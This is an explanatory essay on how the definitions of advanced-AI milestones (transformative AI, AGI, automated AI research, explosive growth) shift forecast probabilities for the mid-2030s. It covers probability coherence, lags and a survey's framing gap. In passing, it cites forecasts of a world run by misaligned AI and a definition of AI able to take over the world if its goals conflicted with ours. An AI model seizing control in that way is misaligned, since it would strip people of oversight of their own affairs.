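# How Milestone Definitions Change Estimated Probabilities of Advanced AI by the Mid-2030s

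## Four milestones and the ten percent threshold

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how likely some development in AI is by a given date. They come from surveys, users of forecasting platforms, economists, and individual forecasters. These forecasts cover at least four different events: a change in society on the scale of the industrial revolution, an AI system about as broadly capable as a person, the handover of AI research to AI, and a world economy growing roughly ten times as fast as it does today. Commentators tend to quote the results side by side, as though every forecaster had answered the same question about when "advanced AI" will arrive.

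Wording alone can move a forecast by a decade. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. In aggregate, the respondents gave a ten percent chance that by 2027 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation, the ten percent date was 2037. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two descriptions seem to refer to nearly the same event. Yet the respondents gave human-level AI at least a ten percent chance by 2035 only when it was defined by tasks rather than occupations.

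Sorting forecasts by milestone resolves only part of the disagreement between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, traces much of the apparent disagreement to forecasters using different definitions and predicting different things, whether technical capability, operational deployment or the transformation of society. It also reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

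Milestone definitions differ in the stage at which they count a milestone as reached. Some concern what a system can do in a laboratory. Others concern feasibility, meaning what someone could build if they chose to. Still others concern effects that appear only after firms, governments and households adopt the technology. For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Even specialists confuse these stages. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's question about occupations as one that requires economic deployment, although respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

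### Transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its impact. The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It covers AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". It doesn't require a humanlike mind, so a system that greatly accelerated a few important sciences could qualify even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

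Karnofsky thought this left too much room for judgment and added a more detailed version, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016 or behind more than half of world wages;
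- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

The condition about jobs depends on what AI could do at a given price, whereas the short definition requires the transition to actually happen. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expected anything that met the detailed one to meet the short one too. Two people who forecast "TAI by 2036" may therefore be predicting quite different things, since one may mean that the transition will be under way by then and the other only that it will be possible.

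Readers also tend to underestimate the size of the change. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. In his chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Muehlhauser added in a note that the full impact need not arrive within the forecast period, so long as it was more or less locked in. This makes the forecast hard to check, because no statistic shows whether a future transformation has become inevitable.

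Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four earlier definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. They based their own definitions on what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They distinguished three levels by how many parts of life the change affects and how large it is. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a pervasive rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI shifts the measures of human progress themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

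Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" (TAI) for a much weaker milestone than Karnofsky does; his version corresponds to their "radically transformative AI". Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity can therefore assign a high probability to TAI by 2035 under their definition and a low one under Karnofsky's. Below, TAI has Karnofsky's meaning unless a source sets another threshold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define each level by the *potential* for change because, they argue, nobody can say in advance whether a type of system will actually cause it. This again shifts the milestone from an effect towards a capability.

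Other sources use the same label for different thresholds. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, used the term for AI that transforms society by replacing humans in 50 percent or more of economically useful work. Labour statistics could in principle show whether AI had reached that threshold. Historians and economists would probably judge whether it had met the broader definitions, some years after the fact.

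### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by breadth of ability, meaning roughly human-level performance across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how high "human level" is and how many tasks count as "most". *AGI*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces the term to a 1997 paper on international security, which described systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled one. METR reserves the term for systems that automate nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that take months. METR's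 definition is stricter than OpenAI's in requiring nearly all work rather than most, but looser in excluding physical work.

The test-based definition of AGI replaces such phrases with a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 percent of a total score, and a system reaches AGI at 100 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. One such gap would keep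 a system from counting as AGI even if it excelled at everything else.

Anyone can give these tests by hand, so the result does not depend on a company's announcement. Deciding whether a system meets the definition still takes some judgment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, points out that the definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. A perfect score also would not show that anyone had lost a job. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they measure human-level AI and not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

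Definitions based on job performance come closer to what most people care about, but it is harder to tell when they have been met. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that outperforming humans at most valuable work is a property of the world, not of an AI system alone. For example, whether AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society allows it to run experiments on people. Because no laboratory can test for that, they argue that declaring a system to be AGI can be meaningful only in retrospect. They also criticize definitions based on tests, which they think encourage developers to build systems that beat the tests without being useful.

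Both criticisms seem right, but they are hard to address together, because a milestone that a laboratory can verify may have little to do with the economy, while one tied to the economy may take years to verify. Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility, which avoids the problem of slow adoption but leaves open how anyone would establish that machines *could* do every job.

Another, simpler problem with the looser definitions is that some people think AI already meets them. The economist Tyler Cowen said that o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, was AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing in 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, mentions an article in *Nature* that argued the same for the leading models of that year. Ord's own standard is somewhat higher, but he agrees that the question is now debatable. Without a stated definition, a probability of "AGI by 2035" could refer to something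 a decade away or something that has already happened.

### Automation of AI research

A third group of forecasts covers when AI systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, which METR describes as discovering and implementing improvements to AI capabilities. Thresholds range from writing the code to running the whole process, including choosing what to investigate. Grace and colleagues included "AI researcher" among the occupations in their survey and counted it as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues suggest a lower threshold, at which planners who assume a long wait for AGI should revise that assumption if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research.

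Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offered more concrete markers. One wanted to see an AI system propose a new approach to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, and verify that it works at 30 billion parameters. Another watched METR's task horizons, which track how long a task AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, and planned on that length doubling about every four months. The horizon measures ability on set tasks, so it could grow very long before a company handed its research over to AI.

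Staff at a few AI companies would be the first to notice this milestone. Sarma and colleagues think these companies are best placed to track it, but expect them to hesitate to share the figures and consider outsiders' inferences from indirect signals far less reliable. The milestone could therefore be reached well before outsiders could confirm it. It also requires very little adoption because the only users who matter are the laboratories themselves, unlike milestones that require hospitals, factories and governments to change how they work. It doesn't have to coincide with AGI either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that automated research would bring unlimited speedups, note that the world might have AGI while still far from AI that recursively improves itself, or the reverse.

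### Explosive growth

The economists' milestone is the most exact of the four. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent a year, roughly the present rate, and in under three years at 30 percent.

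*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the rule. Real GWP in a year must exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year:

GWP(t) > 1.3 × max GWP(s), over all years s before t

The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from disaster. Suppose a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60, and output then rebounded to 90 in a single year. Output would have grown 50 percent that year, but the year would not count because output would still be below its old peak. The paper also defines output by the figures that statistical agencies publish, so the agencies would identify the milestone, after their usual reporting delay. The milestone measures effects after adoption, so a machine that could do all human work but sat unused would contribute nothing to it.

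Explosive growth is a more demanding standard than matching the industrial revolution, though the two are often paired. Annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3 percent, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. AI could plausibly match the industrial revolution in importance without growth ever approaching 30 percent. Some forecasters have nonetheless merged the two milestones, including Ajeya Cotra, who used TAI in a draft report for Open Philanthropy to mean AI that drives growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year.

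### AGI measured in money

Two well-known definitions of AGI refer to money and fit none of the four groups neatly. One comes from the partnership contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a firmer definition than the charter's. Simon Willison (2026) covers the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that the press reported in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. That is about 0.1% of annual world output, and a firm could in principle earn it with one popular and rather narrow product. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify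 any declaration of AGI. By April 2026 Microsoft was describing OpenAI's payments to it as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies.

The other definition is world economic growth of 10 percent a year, which METR lists among definitions of AGI that focus on economic effects. It comes from *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2025 interview with Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was a world growing at 10 percent. He was proposing a replacement for AGI more than a definition of it. The milestone measures economic growth, although it is now used as a definition of AGI, and its threshold is a third of the usual one for explosive growth.

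| Milestone | What it measures | Who would notice | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI | Change in society on the scale of the industrial revolution | Historians and economists, mostly in retrospect | Effects after adoption; feasibility in some versions |
| AGI defined by tests | Scores on a written list of tests | Anyone able to run the tests | Ability in a laboratory |
| AGI defined by job performance | Share of human work that AI does better | Employers and economists, with room for dispute | Feasibility or adoption, depending on the wording |
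| Automation of AI research | Share of AI research and engineering that AI can do | Staff of leading AI companies | Ability, and use inside a few companies |
| Explosive growth | Yearly growth of gross world product above 30 percent | Statistical agencies | Effects after adoption |

### Probabilities, medians and resolution criteria

Nearly all the figures in this field are cumulative probabilities. Each gives the probability, F(t), that a milestone has occurred by year t. F(t) can rise or stay level as t increases, but it cannot fall. It may never reach 100 percent, because a forecaster may think the milestone might never occur.

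The median is the year in which F reaches 50 percent. Forecasters quote it more often than any other number, but it is a poor guide to the probability by a fixed near date. Suppose two forecasters both give 2045 as their median for TAI. One is fairly sure and does not reach ten percent until 2040, so her probability for 2035 is below ten percent. The other is much less sure and reaches ten percent in 2030, so his probability for 2035 is at least ten percent and probably well above it. A median later than 2035 shows only that the probability by 2035 is below 50 percent. Whether it is also below ten percent depends on the year in which the forecaster reaches ten percent.

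Ord's own forecast reaches ten percent about nine years before its median. He defines TAI loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years after he wrote. He therefore reaches ten percent around 2029, and he puts the chance within five years at about one in five. A reader who saw only the median could easily think he expects little before the late 2030s.

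Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Good criteria specify the threshold, the deadline and the evidence that will settle the question. Forecasting platforms depend on them, so they favor questions that can be settled clearly. For example, one Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" is decided using exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Explosive growth can be given usable criteria with almost no extra work. TAI in Karnofsky's sense has never had good criteria, so forecasters may still disagree in 2036 about whose forecasts were right.

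### The ten percent floor and the date convention

A floor claim sets a lower limit on a probability. In the notation above, a ten percent floor for the mid-2030s is the claim that F(2035) is at least 0.1. The figure comes largely from Karnofsky, who in 2016 put the chance of TAI within 20 years at "at least 10%" and explained that Open Philanthropy would rank the risks of advanced AI lower than it planned to if the chance were smaller. The figure was also convenient because surveys already asked AI researchers for the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

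Someone who gives TAI a 12 percent chance by 2035 and someone who gives it an 80 percent chance both accept a floor of ten percent. The floor is also hard to refute, because even a forecaster who gave exactly ten percent expected the event not to happen. Forecasters can also apply the same floor to a different milestone and deadline. In a post for Coefficient Giving, Davidson put at least ten percent on AI driving explosive growth by 2100, which does not commit him to any probability of TAI by 2036.

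Below, "the mid-2030s" means by the end of 2035, except where a source sets its own date. The most common exception is 2036, which Muehlhauser explains is 20 years after Karnofsky made his prediction. Because cumulative probability never falls, a probability of at least ten percent by the end of 2035 implies at least ten percent by the end of 2036, but the reverse does not strictly follow.

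## How the probability of one milestone limits that of another

AI cannot be doing most of the world's paid work in 2035 unless it is able to do that work by then. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance to AI doing the work must therefore give at least a 20 percent chance to AI being able to do it. In most pairs of milestones, neither strictly requires the other. But if a forecaster estimates the probability of one milestone, and how likely a second would be with and without it, those estimates determine the probability of the second. A forecaster can therefore put one milestone well above 10 percent and another well below it without contradiction.

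### When one milestone requires another

Write P(A) for the probability that milestone A happens by some deadline, and P(B) for the probability that B happens by the same deadline. If B cannot happen without A, every possible future that contains B also contains A, so

P(B) ≤ P(A)

If one statement implies another, the forecast for the first must not be higher than the forecast for the second. This rule follows from the axioms of probability, so it applies however the forecaster arrived at the figures. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes it in a set of tests for AI systems that make forecasts.

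A floor on the probability of B is therefore also a floor on the probability of A. Someone who gives explosive growth at least a ten percent chance must give at least ten percent to anything that explosive growth requires. A ceiling on A is also a ceiling on B, so someone who gives automated AI research at most a five percent chance, and thinks explosive growth requires it, can give explosive growth at most five percent. Neither rule works in reverse, because B can be impossible even if A has a high floor, and A can be certain even if B has a low ceiling.

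In 2016, Karnofsky used such a lower bound to defend his estimate of a ten percent chance of TAI within 20 years. He cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom that asked researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for a ten percent chance of HLMI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20-year period. Karnofsky considered HLMI mostly more restrictive than TAI, so a ten percent chance of HLMI supported at least as high a chance of TAI. He gave the survey limited weight because he believed that many respondents had answered more or less off the cuff.

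Karnofsky thought HLMI would probably count as TAI, but not certainly, so TAI could in principle be less probable than HLMI. If the chance that HLMI would count is 90 percent, a 10 percent chance of HLMI guarantees only a 9 percent chance of TAI. For TAI to reach 10 percent too, the remaining point has to come from routes that don't involve HLMI. That gap is small, and he thought there were many such routes. His choice of definition matters more. He based his forecast on his detailed definition, and under the short one he would also have had to allow time for the transition itself to happen.

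A lower bound on the probability of a looser milestone becomes weaker when it is carried over to a stricter one. In a 2021 post that shares its main title with the 2019 expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave TAI more than a ten percent chance by 2036. He also gave at least a 50 percent chance that, if TAI arrived, a world run by digital people, by misaligned AI or by something similarly far-reaching would soon follow. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives a lower bound of only about five percent for that further change.

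One milestone may not require another, even if they look like successive stages of one process. TAI doesn't require AGI, since AI that was good at surveillance and little else might still transform a society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to feel transformative effects long before AI is humanlike in every respect, because its abilities are uneven.

AGI doesn't guarantee TAI either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. Firms would first have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments would have to change laws. They point out that the Roman Empire had steam power but no industrial revolution.

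A forecaster can therefore coherently give either TAI or AGI the higher probability. Someone who gives TAI 30 percent and AGI 15 percent expects that fairly narrow systems might be enough for TAI, while someone with the opposite figures expects adoption to be slow or disappointing. But if AGI is defined as AI that can do most jobs at roughly human cost, it automatically meets Karnofsky's detailed definition of TAI, so AGI can't be more probable than TAI.

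### Combining probabilities

Where B can happen without A, a forecaster needs two conditional probabilities: P(B|A), the probability of B if A happens, and P(B|not A), the probability of B if A does not. Then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

Take a forecaster whose numbers are all invented. She gives a 60 percent chance that AI will have automated AI research by the end of 2035. If it has, she gives a 40 percent chance that a transformation of society will also have happened by then. If it has not, she gives 2 percent. Her probability of transformation is

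0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.248

or about 25 percent. She thinks explosive growth would require a transformation, and gives it a 25 percent chance if there is one. Her probability of explosive growth is therefore 0.248 × 0.25 = 0.062, or about 6 percent.

The same calculation can be done by counting 100 equally likely futures. AI automates its own research in 60 of them. The transformation that defines TAI happens in 24 of those 60 and in roughly one of the other 40. Of these 25 futures, about six also have explosive growth. With the same set of estimates, the forecaster therefore accepts a ten percent floor for automated research and for TAI but rejects it for explosive growth.

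The formula also helps locate the source of a disagreement. A colleague who shares all her conditional probabilities but gives automated research only a 20 percent chance arrives at 9.6 percent for transformation. Another colleague agrees with her on automated research but gives it only a 10 percent chance of leading to transformation by 2035, and arrives at 6.8 percent. Both colleagues reject the ten percent floor for TAI. Rapid progress in automating research should change the first colleague's mind, but it would hardly affect the second, who already expects automated research and doubts its consequences.

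Long chains of conditional probabilities should be used with care. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each between 16 and 95 percent, to get 0.4 percent. It gives a 60 percent chance to the necessary algorithms, 40 percent to fast enough training and 16 percent to low enough running costs. The product of those three alone is below 4 percent.

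One commenter objected that the argument was needlessly conjunctive because it required success at every step, when great success at one could make up for failure at another. As an analogy, the commenter used the sum of five random quantities with symmetrical, bell-shaped distributions, which has a 50 percent chance of being above its average. Requiring all five quantities to be above their own averages lowers the probability to one in 32, or about 3 percent.

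A co-author replied that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities, each of which assumes success at the earlier steps, and that some of the unconditional probabilities would be far lower. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but the reply answers only part of the objection. The product is the probability that every step happens, which equals the probability of the milestone only if every step is necessary. Any chance of reaching the milestone without one of the steps belongs in the P(B|not A) part of the formula, which a simple product sets to zero.

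### The crossing point

When B does require A, P(B|not A) is zero and the formula shrinks to P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A). B then stays below ten percent whenever

P(B|A) < 0.1 / P(A)

| Probability of A | Chance of B, if A happens, at which B reaches ten percent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | about 17% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a forecaster gives automated research (A) a 60 percent chance, a milestone that requires it (B) stays below ten percent only if the forecaster gives B less than about a 17 percent chance once A has happened. If A itself is below ten percent, B is too, whatever the forecaster thinks would follow from A. If B could also happen without A, the threshold is a little lower. The invented forecaster gives transformation a 2 percent chance without automated research, which adds 0.8 percentage points to the total, so transformation would reach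 ten percent if its chance after automated research were about 15 percent instead of 17.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find how probable A must be for B to reach ten percent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* judges explosive growth by the end of this century to be about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work, and calls estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. If explosive growth requires such automation, automation needs a 20 percent chance for explosive growth to reach ten percent under the paper's own estimate, and a 50 percent chance under the lowest estimate it considers reasonable.

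Those results apply to 2100 and provide little information about 2035. Both probabilities in the product have to use the same deadline, and the chance of explosive growth by 2035 may be far lower than the chance by 2100, even if automation comes early. For example, if automation arrived in late 2034, growth would have about a year to reach 30 percent.

### Delay

Suppose that B always follows A, but only after a fixed lag of L years. The chance of B by date t is then the chance that A happened at least L years earlier:

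P(B by t) = P(A by t − L)

In another invented example, a forecaster gives A a 5 percent chance by the end of 2026, 20 percent by the end of 2028, 40 percent by the end of 2031 and 60 percent by the end of 2035. Her probability for B depends heavily on the lag between A and B.

| Lag | A must happen by the end of | Chance of B by the end of 2035 | Same chance, if A happens by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
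| 4 years | 2031 | 40% | 67% |
| 7 years | 2028 | 20% | 33% |
| 9 years | 2026 | 5% | 8% |

This forecaster is certain that A leads to B and thinks A is more likely than not to happen by the deadline. But with a nine-year lag between A and B, she gives B only a 5 percent chance by the same deadline. A low probability for explosive growth by 2035 therefore doesn't show that a forecaster doubts AI will ever cause it.

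Moving the deadline by one year can also move B's probability across the threshold. If the probability of A rises steadily between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, it is 12.5 percent at the end of 2027. With a nine-year lag, B then has a 5 percent chance by the end of 2035 and a 12.5 percent chance by the end of 2036, so the forecaster would accept a ten percent floor for 2036 but reject it for 2035.

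Nobody knows the lag. A forecaster who considers lags of four, seven and nine years equally likely, regardless of when A arrives, can average the three results to get about 22 percent, most of it from the four-year lag. She should also lower this estimate if B might never follow A. If A leads to B only half the time, a seven-year lag gives 10 percent instead of 20.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the economic effects of AI will take decades, would use a much longer lag. With a lag of 20 years, A would need to have happened by 2015. Lags can also come before adoption, and the later A arrives, the less likely B is to follow before the deadline. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the co-author noted that AGI developed in 2038 would leave only about four years to train it to do nearly every human task.

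### Why the gap between two medians is misleading

Subtracting one milestone's median from another's overstates the typical delay between them, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about automating software engineering (SWE) and AI research. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, so its distribution has a long tail on the late side. These tails compound when the stages are added together, which makes the median of the total later than the sum of the separate medians.

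A small invented example shows the effect. A will arrive in 3, 5 or 15 years, and each is equally likely. B will follow 1, 2 or 6 years after that, again with equal chances and regardless of when A arrives. That makes nine equally likely waiting times for B, in years from now:

| | B follows after 1 year | B follows after 2 years | B follows after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 3 years | 4 | 5 | 9 |
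| A in 5 years | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| A in 15 years | 16 | 17 | 21 |

The median of the nine waiting times for B is 9 years. A's median is 5 years, so the medians are four years apart, although the median delay between A and B is only two years. Mistaking the four-year gap for a fixed lag matters most for early deadlines. B has a one in three chance of arriving within six years, because three of the nine waiting times are six years or less. A fixed four-year lag would put that chance at zero, because A can't arrive within two years.

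Greenblatt, for example, forecasts both parity in AI research, the point at which removing the humans would slow the work less than removing the AI, and AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is around 1.75 years. Long tails don't account for all of that difference. The shorter figure assumes that parity arrives before 2035, and Greenblatt expects the remaining step to go faster if parity comes early. For a forecaster who shares this view, applying the same average lag to early and late arrivals would understate the near-term probability of the later milestone.

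### Coherent and incoherent differences

A forecaster can coherently give two milestones different probabilities if the difference reflects what each milestone requires. Greenblatt, for example, gave parity in AI research a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028. He gave full automation, where removing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5 percent, perhaps a 26 percent chance by the same date. Full automation is the stricter condition, so no belief about the pace of AI progress could justify giving it the higher probability.

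Incoherence can be harder to spot when neither milestone requires the other. If the invented forecaster had given transformation a 35 percent chance instead of 25 percent, she would have contradicted her own conditional probabilities, even though 35 percent looks reasonable beside her 60 percent for automated research. To be consistent, she would have to raise one of those conditional probabilities, raise her probability of automated research, or lower the 35 percent.

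Professional forecasters have also given a stricter event a higher probability. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, since they require it, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

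Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the invasion supplying a plausible cause. People find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and the higher conditional figure raises their estimate of the joint probability. A detailed account of how AI might automate its own research, transform the economy and set off explosive growth could similarly mislead readers, because each step makes the story more convincing even though it adds another event that has to happen.

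None of the analysts in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Similarly, if one panel publishes a higher probability for a strict AI milestone than another panel does for a looser one, the panels may simply disagree about AI. A forecaster who seems to rate a stricter milestone as more likely than a looser one may have a different definition in mind. In an earlier study by Tversky and Kahneman, most respondents judged a description more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher, possibly because they took "teacher" to mean a teacher of other subjects.

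The way a question is asked strongly affects how often people judge two conditions together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25 percent when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it fell to 11 percent. Forecasters of AI milestones can use both methods by estimating A before B and by estimating how many of 100 possible futures include each.

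Coherent forecasts can still be wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) adjusted a set of forecasts by the smallest amount that made them fully consistent. This barely improved their Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the probabilities and the outcomes. When a language model revised the forecasts to satisfy the same rules, the score became about 4 percent worse. The invented forecaster's probabilities of 60, 25 and 6 percent for automated research, transformation and explosive growth are coherent, and they would remain coherent at 6, 2.5 and 0.6 percent.

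## A survey experiment on automating tasks and automating occupations

Like the analysts in Istanbul, the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 each saw only one version of a question. One random group of 1,714 people forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and another of 774 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their answers were decades apart. Because the groups were random, differences in expertise or temperament can't explain the gap. The response rate of only 15 percent can't explain it either, because although the people who replied may well differ from those who didn't, that applies to both groups.

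### The two questions

The task question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined here as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. The occupation question was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which applies the same standard to every occupation.

Both questions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both were also about feasibility rather than adoption, so either milestone could be reached while people still held every job.

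Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers' results page, explains, half of each group named the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half gave the probability for three fixed periods, starting with 10 and 20 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves, with two adjustable parameters, that start at zero and climb towards 100 percent. The published forecast is the average of these curves:

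F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives for year t, and n is the number of respondents. The average may not be close to any respondent's estimate. For example, if nine respondents give a milestone a 0% chance of happening by 2035 and one gives it a 100% chance, F(2035) is 10%.

### Where each forecast stood for 2035

The averaged forecasts reached a 10 percent probability in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years. They reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

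Neither pair of dates gives a figure for 2035, but *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) provides enough data to estimate one. It shows the original curves reaching 20 percent in 2031 for tasks and 2051 for occupations. It also reports raw answers for 2033 and 2043 from the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods. The figures below are approximate because they assume a straight line between the nearest known points.

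| Chance by the end of 2035 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Published average of all respondents | about 28% | about 9% |
| Average answer, fixed periods only | about 22% | about 7% |
| Median answer, fixed periods only | about 14% | below 1% |

In every row, the 10 percent threshold falls between the probabilities for the two milestones. The published average for occupations is just below the threshold, and a deadline two years later would have put it above. The median respondent was much more sceptical, giving a zero percent chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years and a 2 percent chance within twenty. A minority who gave high probabilities pulled the average up. Saying that "AI researchers give full automation about a nine percent chance by 2035" would therefore report the average correctly but misrepresent what most of the researchers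 answered.

Adamczewski also criticises the gamma curves. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, and the worst fits missed the point at 10 or 90 percent. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Such errors could have seriously distorted the ten percent date, but the averages barely changed when Adamczewski substituted curves that match all three points exactly.

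His other proposal is to merge the two questions into a single forecast, which, using medians, reaches 20 percent in 2048 and 50 percent in 2073. He argues that publishing two results lets readers choose the one they prefer, and he has some evidence that they do. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, seven reported at least one of the forecasts. Six of those gave only the one for tasks, and the other gave both. The survey's reputation for short timelines thus rests mostly on one of its two questions. Merging them is reasonable if they describe the same event, but it would hide that only one of the forecasts passes ten percent by 2035.

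### Why the answers differ

If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. Instead, the average probability of FAOL by 2035 is about a third of that for HLMI. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why, but they offer several possible reasons.

The gap may be a framing effect, meaning that both questions describe the same event and respondents answered differently because of the wording. Or respondents may have taken "tasks" and "occupations" to mean different things. When Grace and colleagues tested the questions in interviews, it seemed possible that people thought of occupations as including physical work and tasks as excluding it. An occupation might also involve more than its tasks, if part of the job is working out which tasks need doing.

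The lead-up to the questions also differed. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a year for that too. After that, they could hardly give an earlier year for all occupations together. The group that forecast HLMI was not asked these preliminary questions, and may never have thought about the jobs that are hardest to automate.

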